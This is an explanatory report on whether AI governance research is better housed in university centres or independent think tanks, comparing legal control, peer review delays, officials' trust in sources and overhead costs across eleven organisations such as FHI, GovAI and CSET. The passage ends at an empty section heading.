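# University centres and independent think tanks as homes for AI governance research

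## What are the two kinds of home, and which organisations are compared?

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should make decisions about artificial intelligence. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, organises its work around four questions: how developers can build and release general-purpose systems responsibly, how governments can regulate them, what international coordination can achieve, and what effects decisions about access to computing power have. In a typical example, Oxford researchers gave evidence to British MPs that the UK cannot rely on continued access to the world's most advanced AI, according to a news item on the Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality* page.

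Philanthropists pay for much AI governance research, and they can place it in a university centre or an independent think tank. A university centre is a research group inside a university. An independent think tank is a policy research organisation with its own legal identity, board and bank account. The two differ in who holds the legal powers behind their operations, though they can look similar from outside because both have a director, a website and a list of publications.

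### Who employs, signs, hires and closes

A university employs the staff of its research centres, even where a centre's director picks the candidate. In 2023, for example, the Oxford Martin School advertised for someone to run the daily operations of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group it hosts at Oxford (University of Oxford, *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The post was for a fixed three years, and the manager would report to the Initiative's co-director and also to the school's head of administration and finance. A think tank employs its own staff, who answer ultimately to its executive director and board.

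A grant usually comes with a contract, which a centre cannot enter into because it is not a legal entity. The University of Sheffield's *Authorised signatories*, guidance for researchers at another English university, states that all contracts are with the university and that only its director of finance may authorise staff to sign them. It explains that central signing helps the university recover its costs, keep its intellectual property, refuse onerous terms and protect its researchers' right to publish. According to *Award review setup*, from Georgetown University in Washington, only one office there can bind the university to an agreement with a research sponsor. The lead researcher may have a signature line, but the agreement does not take full effect until an official from that office signs too. The University of Oxford lets its vice-chancellor, registrar, chief financial officer and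 executive director of research services sign research contracts, and each of them may delegate this power.

Under the University of Oxford's *Contract management guidelines*, a person may have authority to sign a contract but not to commit the money in it. Somebody with financial authority must then approve the commitment first. So the director of a centre may persuade a donor to give several million pounds but be unable to accept the money, or hire a contractor with it, until other people agree. The money sits in the university's accounts, although the donor and director may both think of it as the centre's.

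Some centres are less bound by their host university's spending rules because they keep some of their money with an outside charity. The rules don't apply to money in the charity's account, though they still apply to anyone on the university's payroll. For example, Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, once recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for the running costs of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford institute for philosophy, economics and psychology. The money went through both Oxford University and an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation.

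Legal status also determines who owns the name. A centre that is not a legal person cannot own a trade mark or a web domain, so these normally belong to the university, and a group that wants to leave has to agree with the university on what it can take. A think tank owns its name and keeps it if it moves.

The two kinds of home also differ in who controls hiring and closure. A host university can stop a centre from recruiting even when donors are willing to pay, and it can close the centre altogether. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did both to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a group that studied large risks to humanity and closed in April 2024. To hire, an independent think tank needs only money and its board's agreement. It can close because its board decides to close it or because it runs out of money. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington with no parent institution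 to turn to, shut down after two years for lack of funding, according to Kraus in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of the group's newsletter.

### The hybrid

Some groups work like a think tank but sit inside a university. The clearest example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch it. The funder's account of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes CSET as a new think tank. CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a job advertisement from September 2026, still describes it as a policy research organisation within the university's Walsh School of Foreign Service.

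CSET produces the kind of work a think tank does, but it is legally a university centre because Georgetown signs for and receives its grant. Its founding team had more of a government background than a typical academic department. The first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, the lead analyst came from the CIA, and the head of data science had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. They planned to write briefings with practical options for policymakers and to prepare staff and students for government jobs.

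In *How to set up an academic think tank*, Grant (2024) argues that academic incentives make it hard to copy a think tank into a university. Grant spent 12 years at RAND, the large American policy research organisation, and then helped set up the Policy Institute at King's College London. Academics advance by publishing papers, winning research grants and teaching, but a group that exists to influence policy needs people with other goals. Grant therefore advises universities to appoint a leader from outside higher education, to keep the group out of any single faculty because policy problems span disciplines, and to write new kinds of employment contract for staff who are neither academics nor administrators.

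Grant offers these as hypotheses, and the examples only partly fit them. The King's institute sits in a faculty, and people there thought the arrangement worked. CSET recruited its leader and much of its staff from government, as Grant would recommend, but it belongs to one school. The advice about staffing looks better supported than the advice about location, though neither has been properly tested.

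### Coefficient Giving

Several of the groups receive funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on Coefficient Giving to investigate and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes ranging from global health to farm animal welfare. Other donors now use it too, and supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. It began funding research on AI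 in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Its recent grants in this field include £4,251,555 over four years to the University of Oxford, which Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* dates to March 2025.

### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from eleven organisations. Four began in Oxford: FHI, GPI, GovAI and the AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford Martin School announced the AI Governance Initiative's launch in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023). Two are at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The other five are American. Few of the eleven have a single funder. FHI's donors, for instance, included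 Elon Musk, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* (2024).

| Organisation | Founded | Host or legal form | Main or best-known funder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Several, including Elon Musk | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | University of Oxford | Coefficient Giving | Closed July 2025 |
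| GovAI | 2018 | Part of FHI until 2021, then an independent non-profit | Philanthropic donors | Open |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | Oxford Martin School | Coefficient Giving, for its technical programme | Open, November 2026 |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | Mixed donors and research grants | Open, September 2026 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity | Leverhulme Trust | Open, September 2026 |
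| CSET | 2019 | Hybrid: Georgetown, Walsh School of Foreign Service | Coefficient Giving | Open, September 2026 |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Began at New York University, later independent | Foundations | Open in 2025 |
| RAND | 1948 | Independent non-profit | US government | Open in 2025 |
| Institute for Law and AI | About 2020 | Independent non-profit | Philanthropic donors | Open in 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | Independent non-profit for advocacy | Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others | Closed 2025 |

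### Four meanings of staying power

A funder who asks which kind of home lasts longer could mean four different things. The simplest is whether the organisation survives, with staff, an income and its name. This is easy to check but also easy to overrate, because a centre can keep its name after it has moved on to other subjects.

A programme of work can also outlive the organisation that started it. GovAI was part of FHI until 2021 and had become a separate non-profit by the time FHI closed. A tally of surviving organisations would count FHI as a loss, but anyone who had paid it to build up AI governance research could still see a group doing that work.

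The funder may instead care about the people an organisation trains. GovAI's alumni have taken jobs in government, at AI companies and at other think tanks, and most of them presumably still work on AI. The Global Priorities Institute's record is harder to judge. Its programme for young economists sent people to Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and eight other universities, but they may no longer work on the institute's questions.

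Ideas are the hardest to trace. In its closing statement, FHI said that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now pursue topics that once had a precarious place at the edge of one philosophy department. This is FHI's own assessment, and some of those topics might have spread without it. The Center for AI Policy's model law, which would have had independent auditors check the most advanced AI systems, has fared less well. After the center closed, a former employee wrote in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" stands for AI safety) that no other advocacy group seemed to be developing similar legislation. The text survives in a package of internal documents that the same person put together for any successor, but it is not in use if nobody is promoting it.

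Which meaning matters depends on what the money was for. A centre that closes after ten years may have done its job if the aim was to train researchers, but the organisation must still exist if the aim was to have trusted advisers available when a legislature finally acts. Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, made this argument in a last appeal for funds, saying that the center's relationships with congressional staff were an investment in a time when Congress would want a plan, and that closure would damage them.

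### How far eleven cases can go

The eleven organisations are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. GovAI came out of FHI. Robert Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the initiative's *Robert Trager* page. Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, worked at Open Philanthropy before it funded CSET, and was a GovAI affiliate in between, according to CSET's *Helen Toner* page. FHI and GPI, both at Oxford, closed within sixteen months of each other, so their closures might reflect something particular to Oxford rather than provide two separate pieces of evidence about universities.

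The more serious difficulty is that founders and funders chose the homes. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford when he founded GovAI there. Open Philanthropy backed CSET in large part because of Matheny, and said at the outset that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. If leaders with excellent government contacts tend to end up in hybrids, hybrids would look durable and influential even if being a hybrid contributed nothing.

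The choice also depends on the kind of work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Oxford supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, which would be hard to arrange without a university. The Center for AI Policy wanted to tell Congress which bills to pass, so it became a 501(c)(4), a US tax category that let it campaign openly for particular laws and candidates but meant its donors could not deduct their gifts from tax. The former employee estimates that about 38% of American giving comes through channels that often cannot support such groups. In the same essay, the former employee also attributes the center's closure to hiring mistakes and funders' preference for research over advocacy. With so many causes, the closure is better evidence about advocacy groups than about research think tanks.

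The organisations' ages also make the count harder to interpret. FHI, the university centre, closed after 19 years, while GovAI, the think tank, is still open but has been independent for about five. Counting FHI as a failure and GovAI as a success would ignore that difference.

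## Is peer review worth the wait?

University researchers usually send their work to academic journals, which ask outside experts to review it before publication (peer review). Think tanks mostly publish their own reports after checking them in-house or asking a few outsiders for comments, which is faster. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, found that social science articles took 14 months on average from submission to publication. A funder who wants to influence a rule already in draft cannot wait that long.

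The case for waiting is that peer review catches errors and that officials trust reviewed work more. Nobody appears to have tested whether it catches errors in AI policy research. Government analysts do trust academics more than think tanks, but in the best experiment on the subject they were responding to the name of a university, which its researchers can put on a report without waiting for review.

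### What each process checks

An author submits a finished manuscript to one journal at a time, since most journals refuse work that another is considering. An editor reads it first and may reject it within days. Otherwise, the editor sends it to referees, usually two or three researchers in the same field who work unpaid. They report on whether the methods support the conclusions and whether the paper adds anything new. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes, and selective journals may ask for several rounds. After acceptance, the publisher edits and typesets the article. A journal that still prints issues then puts it in a queue, where it can wait a year or more.

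Referees are good at spotting a weak method or a rival explanation that the author has ignored. They rarely rerun the analysis, so they can miss coding mistakes and invented data. They also have little reason to ask whether a regulator has the legal power to do what a paper recommends, though for a policy paper that may matter more than novelty.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences instead. Everyone submits by the same deadline, and the organisers assign each paper to several reviewers, who usually do not know who wrote it. The authors get a short period to answer criticism, and the organisers announce all the decisions on one day. For the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning meeting, authors submitted by 1 October 2024 and received decisions in late January 2025. The wait is short and predictable, but it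 leaves little time for major revisions. Reviewers who can judge an experiment may also know nothing about government, so the process suits a paper on detecting large training runs but not a proposal for a licensing agency.

In the United States, law students edit most of the leading law journals and choose the articles. Authors can submit to many of these journals at once and use an offer from one to hurry another. After accepting an article, the students check its footnotes against the sources, which catches misquotations that a scientific referee would overlook. They are less able to judge whether a technical argument about AI is right. Björk and Solomon found no study of how long law reviews take, but they cite several authors, including the judge Richard Posner, who put the delays well below those in other fields.

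Think tanks have no common procedure for peer review. On Think Tanks, a website about how such organisations work, describes a model in which review is compulsory and in writing. The rules set out which products need review, who picks the reviewers and what criteria they apply. One criterion is that the report delivers what the grant or contract asked for, which no journal would check. In practice, of ten think tanks in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet countries, nine had some form of peer review but only four had a written policy.

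RAND has one of the more developed review systems. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* lists six headings for judging work: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigour, transparency and legitimacy. RAND applies them when a project starts, while it is under way and when a draft is ready, so a reviewer can object to a poor research design before the team has spent the money. A journal referee normally sees only the finished paper. The standards also cover whether work is timely and feasible, but they set no minimum number of reviewers, so an outsider cannot tell from them how hard RAND tested a particular report. RAND does disclose who paid for its published research, according to its *Research Integrity*, so readers can at least look for bias.

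RTI Press (2024), the publishing arm of the North Carolina research institute RTI International, uses expert reviewers from inside and outside the institute. It requires at least two reviews, but only one for a policy brief, the product a busy official is most likely to read.

According to CSET's 2025 job advertisement *Director of Analysis*, the director manages external review and checks that methods and recommendations are sound, but also has to keep reports timely and help with fundraising. A journal editor is under much less pressure to publish any one article. In Britain, the Council on Geostrategy's *Editorial policy* provides for internal review of everything and outside review of substantive papers. The internal reviewers check facts and logic, but also whether a piece fits the council's strategic objectives, which would be improper for a journal referee.

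The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, publish the reviewers' names with each report but keep their comments confidential. Readers can see whether suitable people reviewed the draft, but not whether the authors listened to them.

Journals and think tanks differ most in who can stop publication. A journal editor can reject a paper even if the author's employer likes it. A think tank picks its own reviewers and decides what to do with their advice. A university centre has the same control when it publishes a report on its own website.

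### How long the wait is

Björk and Solomon took 20 articles from each of 135 journals, working backwards from the end of 2012, and compared the dates of submission, acceptance and publication. The average wait was 12.2 months, but some fields were twice as slow as others.

| Field | Submission to acceptance (months) | Acceptance to publication (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
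| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and humanities | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All fields | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

In social science, more than half of the publication delay came after peer review, while the accepted article waited for typesetting and a place in an issue. Journals that had been free to read online from the start took only 1.8 months over this stage, although the sample included just seven of them. Some traditional journals had also begun to post accepted articles online before printing them. A social scientist today may therefore have a reviewed paper to share after about six months.

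These figures leave out time lost to earlier rejections, because they count only from submission to the journal that finally publishes the article. If two other journals each took four months to reject it, the author has already waited eight months. The sample also includes only journals that print their submission dates, and the publishers Elsevier and Springer accounted for more than half of it. The data are now 14 years old, and waits can change a good deal in that time. Björk and Solomon cite the economist Glenn Ellison, who found that review at five leading economics journals took 8.7 months in 1970 and 20.7 months in 1999.

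Think tanks seldom publish the dates needed for the same calculation, but CSET's early output of about one analysis a week gives some idea of what is possible. The centre opened in January 2019, issued its first papers that September and published its 50th analysis a year later, according to its review of its first three years.

Think tank research can also be slow when the subject demands it. In *CSET*, an interview with Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said that CSET gave an analyst named Saif Khan several years to study the semiconductor industry. Khan found that the capacity to make chip-manufacturing equipment lay in democratic countries, and worked out what governments could do with that fact. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a report from the Institute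 for Security and Technology, another American think tank. The project took 11 months, from October 2025 to September 2026. The report was public at that point, whereas a journal article would only then have been ready to submit.

### Could a paper have reached the EU's code of practice?

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, called for a code of practice to show developers of general-purpose AI models how to comply. Work began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The independent experts who chaired the working groups published a first draft on 14 November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, about four on the second and under three on the third. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the rules it covered began to apply.

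Suppose a researcher had a finished paper on the day of the first meeting. If we use Björk and Solomon's averages for the journals and assume that a think tank's review takes a month, the paper would have become available as follows.

| Route | When the paper is ready | Earliest text it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment or preprint | Within days | First draft |
| Think tank brief with one outside review | End of October 2024 | First draft, narrowly |
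| ICLR conference paper | Accepted in late January 2025 | Third draft |
| Social science journal | Accepted in early April 2025, published in December 2025 | Final code, if the author circulates it on acceptance |
| Economics journal | Accepted in late August 2025, published in March 2026 | None |

An author who wanted a social science article in print by the first draft of the code would have had to submit it in September 2023. EU negotiators did not agree on the AI Act until that December, so the author would have been commenting on a code that no law yet called for.

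Journals look too slow only for contributions with a short deadline, such as a comment on the wording of a clause, which has to arrive within the two or four weeks when the drafters are asking for comments. A method for testing models, or a good definition of a systemic risk, is still useful if it was published three years earlier. Khan's years of work on semiconductors proved useful in this way. The difficulty for a funder is that somebody has to choose the subject long before any government has shown an interest in it.

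### Whose research officials believe

In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment that tested whether officials judge research by its source. Civil servants in British Columbia read excerpts from studies of the minimum wage and of income splitting, a tax policy, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half saw the real authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random but left the text unchanged, so any systematic difference in the ratings came from the names.

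A paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest credibility rating of the minimum wage studies when it was credited to Fraser. When Doberstein credited it to academics at the University of Toronto instead, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. Crediting a real University of Toronto paper to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cut the odds by 68%.

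Suppose a third of readers would have called the Fraser paper credible, which is odds of one to two. Multiplying those odds by almost four gives almost two to one, or just under two-thirds of readers.

Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, a conference paper covering 701 analysts in the four provinces, reports a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups. In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein criticises many officials for taking shortcuts and accepting academics' work uncritically.

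This is strong evidence that an institution's name affects credibility, but it tells us little about peer review. The Fraser paper was a think tank report, and it gained credibility when a university's name appeared on it. If officials who work on AI behave the same way, a university centre gets much of its credibility from the university's name, whether or not it waits for peer review.

Officials may not treat AI policy reports the same way. Left and right have long disagreed about the minimum wage, and Canadian officials know which side the Fraser Institute is on. Doberstein acknowledges that a handful of think tanks have no obvious ideological bent. Many AI policy groups have no clear party label either, so the penalty for them may be smaller. On the other hand, officials may find AI harder to judge for themselves. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, reported in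 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, described policymakers who depend on industry for expertise and struggle to tell hype from technical reality. People who cannot assess a report have more reason to rely on who published it. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and no published experiment seems to have repeated Doberstein's test with AI policy reports.

One experiment tested the words "peer-reviewed", though not on officials. In *Speaking truth in power*, Bergner and Desmarais worked with an advocacy group that sent its email list different versions of the same appeal. A reference to peer-reviewed evidence raised the share of general activists who took action by about one percentage point, but lowered it among scientific experts by four to five points. Taking action is different from finding a claim credible, so the result is weak evidence of how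 a ministry would read a report, but it is a reason not to assume that the label always helps.

### What officials use

An official can find a paper credible but not useful. For the *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) wrote to 915 people who had held senior national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush. The 234 who completed the survey rated how useful several kinds of social science research were to policymakers.

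| Kind of research | "Very useful" | "Not very useful" or "not useful at all" |
|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% | 3% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 3% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 6% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 30% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 45% |
| Formal models | 4% | 59% |

The lowest-ranked methods are among those academic referees in political science and economics tend to reward. LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) quotes Avey and Desch's conclusion that the gap between scholarship and officials' needs is widest at the top of government and tends to be wider among better-educated officials. Asked for an example of useless research, one official wrote that any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages qualified. Another wrote that most social science was too far behind events to be helpful.

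These officials still paid attention to academics. Forty-five per cent related social science arguments to their work at least a few times a week. Most of those who used such arguments treated them as intellectual background, and only 13% applied them directly. Newspapers were a very important source of information for 64%, compared with 18% for academic books and articles. Eighty-seven per cent said international relations scholars should contribute informal advice, and 72% said they should contribute new knowledge.

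Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that the survey's respondents came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and were fairly senior. Junior staff may read more. The survey was also about international relations, not AI policy. Only 15% of the officials rated the natural and computational sciences as very useful to policymakers, a figure that would presumably be higher in an office that has to decide whether an AI model is dangerous. Their dislike of formal models may carry over to AI policy better than their indifference to computer science.

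In a later survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) asked officials in trade and development as well as security to pick up to three main sources of information on international affairs. About 20% picked academic research, against 48% for internet news and 36% for their professional networks. Most of the officials, 89%, thought that university scholars should create new knowledge for policymakers, and 88% thought that think tank researchers should publish. Public advocacy by think tank researchers had the approval of 72%, but the questionnaire did not offer that option for university scholars. Only 8% of the people contacted replied, and those who did may value research more than most officials do.

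### Why the contrast is blurred

An author's employer does not determine whether a paper has been reviewed. University researchers post preprints, and economists have long circulated working papers, partly to avoid journal delays. Think tank researchers can submit to journals and conferences too. The national security survey had four authors, two from the Institute for Security and Technology and two from the Forecasting Research Institute, and one of the four was also finishing a doctorate at Oxford. The officials who read such work are often familiar with both kinds of institution. In the 2022 survey, 38% had held a position at a university and 29% at a think tank or private foundation.

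University centres and think tanks reward different work. Academics need publications to advance, as Grant argues, so a young researcher at a university has a personal reason to spend a year on revisions that no official will notice. FHI's output did not fit its faculty's standards well, whereas GPI wrote largely for academic journals. A think tank analyst can finish a report, brief people on it and start the next one.

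Many researchers compromise by posting a preprint, briefing officials from it and publishing in a journal later. Officials get the text in time, and the paper still gets an independent check. But referees may force a change to the main finding after officials have already used the first version, and few authors notify everyone they briefed.

### Is fast work more often wrong?

Outside review probably catches some errors, so a funder might reasonably fear that faster work contains more of them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is true for AI policy research. A proper test would take reports and journal articles on the same questions, check their factual claims a few years later and compare the error rates. Counting published corrections would unfairly favour think tanks, because they can quietly replace a file on their websites, while journals have a formal system for correcting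 articles.

Björk and Solomon's figures give some reason to doubt that a longer wait means more checking. Nearly half of the average delay came after acceptance, when the referees had finished. 56% of the variation in review time was between articles in the same journal, which may often reflect how quickly the authors made their revisions. More frequently cited journals took longer to accept papers, but the correlation was weak (0.20).

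Delay can also leave an article about a fast-moving technology out of date by the time it appears, even if it was right when the author submitted it. Björk and Solomon raise this problem for papers that a first-choice journal has rejected, and it is worse for AI than for most subjects.

Peer review is probably most worth the wait when officials will rely for years on a technical claim they cannot check themselves, such as a claim that a certain test reliably detects a dangerous capability. For a comment on a draft rule, a think tank or a university centre could get much of the same protection within weeks by paying two outside experts to review its draft, naming them, and publishing their reviews. The National Academies name their reviewers but do not publish the reviews. A funder can make all three steps a condition of a grant to either kind of institution.

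A funder could also pay for an experiment that separates the effect of peer review on how readers judge a report from the effect of the institution's name, which Doberstein's experiment could not do. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes a study whose participants judged programmes that differed in features such as evaluation method, sample size and location. Researchers could use the same design with AI policy reports, and vary whether the report came from a university or a think tank and whether it had passed peer review, internal review or neither.

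## What does each home cost a funder?

Two outside reviews cost little compared with the salaries of a report's writers and the offices, accountants and lawyers they rely on. A funder usually pays less for the same people at a university than at a think tank, mainly because the university pays part of the bill, though the work itself may be no cheaper there. On plausible assumptions, a team with direct costs of $1 million a year costs about $1.5 million in full at a university and $1.4 million at a think tank. Coefficient Giving's rules would let the university charge only $1.1 million, so the university would have to cover the remaining $400,000 or so.

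### How an overhead rate works

Direct costs are spending tied to one project, such as its researchers' salaries and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, are shared spending such as buildings, payroll and legal staff. Accountants can't measure exactly how much of the payroll office one project uses, so they use an average. They divide the shared costs of research by the direct costs of research and apply the resulting percentage to every project. A university with $50 million of shared research costs and $100 million of direct research costs has an overhead rate of 50%.

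American universities negotiate their indirect cost rates with the federal government. At a rate of 50%, a university receives up to 50 cents on top of each eligible dollar of direct costs (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). Some universities have rates of 60% or higher.

When a university passes part of a federal grant to a partner, most agencies let it charge overhead on at most the first $50,000, according to *Hot Issues in Federal Grant Management* (Leonard, 2026), a set of slides by a consultant who used to negotiate rates for the government. Under that limit, a university that passes $200,000 to a partner gets no overhead on at least $150,000 of it.

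It is also easy to confuse a percentage of direct costs with a percentage of the whole grant. Overhead charged at 50% of direct costs is a third of the total. The difference is smaller at low rates, but it can still put a budget over a funder's limit. If a funder limits overhead to 10% of direct costs, $10 of overhead is allowed in a $110 grant but not in a $100 grant, where it is about 11% of the remaining $90.

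### What the funders allow

That example comes from Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, which limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs. Universities may not charge overhead on money they pass to other groups. In an FAQ for grantees, Coefficient Giving calls the 10% limit non-negotiable and says it typically limits other organisations to 15%. The FAQ is hosted on Notion rather than the funder's own website, but its figure for universities matches the official policy.

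GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) sets the same 10% limit for universities and gives no figure for other grantees. The two funders have shared origins, so their policies are probably not independent judgements of what universities need.

The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, is more flexible. Its *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work* gives a starting rate for universities' indirect costs of 10% of the total grant, or about 11% of direct costs. Hewlett will pay more if a university can show that the extra costs fairly belong to the project. It sets no fixed rate for other American non-profits, and either accepts or discusses the rate an applicant proposes. Hewlett adopted this policy after a survey in which 34% of its grantees said their grant had not covered all their indirect costs, 11% said it had not even covered the direct costs, and 23%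 said they had never discussed indirect costs with Hewlett.

The MacArthur Foundation pays overhead at 29% of project costs. According to its *Indirect Cost Policy*, this rate came from a study of tax filings by more than 130,000 American non-profits, in which 29% was the lowest overhead rate associated with financially healthy organisations. MacArthur also counts a fair share of rent and utilities as project costs, so grantees recover those before adding the 29%. It does not apply the rate to some grants for the general operations of a separately managed centre within a large organisation, a description that fits many university centres.

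| Funder | Limit for universities | Limit for other non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% of direct costs | Usually 15% of direct costs |
| GiveWell | 10% of direct costs | None stated |
| Hewlett Foundation | 10% of the total grant, more with good reason | No fixed rate |
| MacArthur Foundation | No separate rate in its main policy | 29% of project costs, including rent |

Funders could arguably justify paying less towards a university's overheads than towards a think tank's. A university would have a library and a payroll office even without an AI governance centre, and it has income from students and governments to pay for them. A think tank with three donors depends on those donors to cover its overheads.

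Think tanks can also avoid the limits on overhead by raising general support, because the limits generally apply to grants for particular projects. An organisation can spend general support on an audit or a fundraiser as freely as on a researcher. MacArthur excludes such grants from its 29% rule because they have no separate overhead to calculate.

### The same team in two homes

Suppose a small team has direct costs of $1,000,000 a year. If the university's true overhead is 50% of direct costs, the team also uses $500,000 of shared services. Coefficient Giving's rule allows the university to charge $100,000 of that, so the university must cover the other $400,000. That gap would be $150,000 if the true rate were 25%, and $500,000 if it were 60%.

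A think tank has to pay for its own rent, payroll, audit, insurance and fundraising. If rent and utilities come to $100,000, the remaining overhead at MacArthur's 29% rate is $319,000 (29% of $1,100,000). At its usual 15% rate, Coefficient Giving would cover $165,000 of this if it accepted the rent as a direct cost.

| | University centre | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Team's direct costs | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
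| Rent and utilities | Included in overhead | $100,000 |
| Overhead | $500,000 | $319,000 |
| **Full cost** | **$1,500,000** | **$1,419,000** |
| Most that Coefficient Giving would usually pay | $1,100,000 | $1,265,000 |
| Left for somebody else to pay | $400,000 | $154,000 |

The funder pays 15% more at the think tank, although the full cost there is about 5% lower. If the funder refused to treat rent as a direct cost, it would pay at most $1,150,000, and the think tank would have to raise $269,000 elsewhere.

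The comparison of full costs assumes that both employers pay the same salaries. They may not, because most British universities use nationally negotiated pay scales, while a think tank's board can set its own. If the think tank had to pay about 8% more to recruit the same people, its full cost would equal the university's, and any larger premium would make it more expensive.

The overhead figures are uncertain too. A university's rate is an average across the whole institution, and people who need only a desk and a laptop probably cost it less than chemists do. MacArthur's 29% is a minimum for healthy organisations of every kind, and a small think tank may well need more. A $20,000 audit, for example, takes 2% of a $1 million budget but only 0.2% of a $10 million one. The funder's saving at a university is fairly secure because it follows from the funder's own rules, but it is much less clear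 which home uses fewer resources.

### What British universities recover

British universities publish better evidence on costs than American ones do. Each year they report the full economic cost of their activities and how much of it they recover. In these returns, full economic cost means everything a university spends plus a margin for long-term investment. *Annual TRAC 2024-25*, published on 18 August 2026 by the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, covers 128 institutions in England and Northern Ireland and gives separate totals for 150 across the UK.

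| Share of full economic cost recovered, 2024–25 | England and Northern Ireland | Whole UK |
|---|---|---|
| All activities | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| All research | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Research for UK research councils | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Research for UK charities | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Research for "industry", which includes overseas charities | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Training and supervising research students | 44.2% | 44.4% |
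| Research that universities fund themselves | 16.6% | 15.9% |

For every £100 of research that a UK charity sponsors at a university in England or Northern Ireland, the university has to find about £44 elsewhere. Part of that £44 is an investment margin rather than money already spent. Excluding the margin, charities would cover roughly 60% of the cost.

A gift from an American foundation falls in the "industry" row, where recovery is higher. That row also includes companies, which may pay the full price or more, so a funder can learn little about its own grants from the average. The £4,251,555 grant to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative is a more specific example. If Oxford charged the full 10%, the grant would consist of £3,865,050 in direct costs and £386,505 in overhead. Both figures are whole pounds, which is consistent with a 10% charge, though one in eleven whole-pound grants would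 divide this way by chance. If the true overhead were 50%, Oxford would have to find about £1.5 million more over the four years.

The government covers some of the shortfall. Universities in England and Northern Ireland received £2.1 billion in general research funding that they could use for work that benefits the public. Without it, they would have recovered only about 54% of the cost of their research.

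Overseas students are the other large source of money. Teaching fee-paying students, most of them from abroad, earned these universities a surplus of £3.57 billion, but research lost them £5.49 billion. The number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7% that year. Restructuring costs rose by 46.7% after what Times Higher Education's *Universities' research costs shortfall rises again* (2026) describes as a tumultuous year of job cuts. A university that could once easily cover a centre's overhead may now have to cut something else to pay for it.

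### The American dispute over a 15% cap

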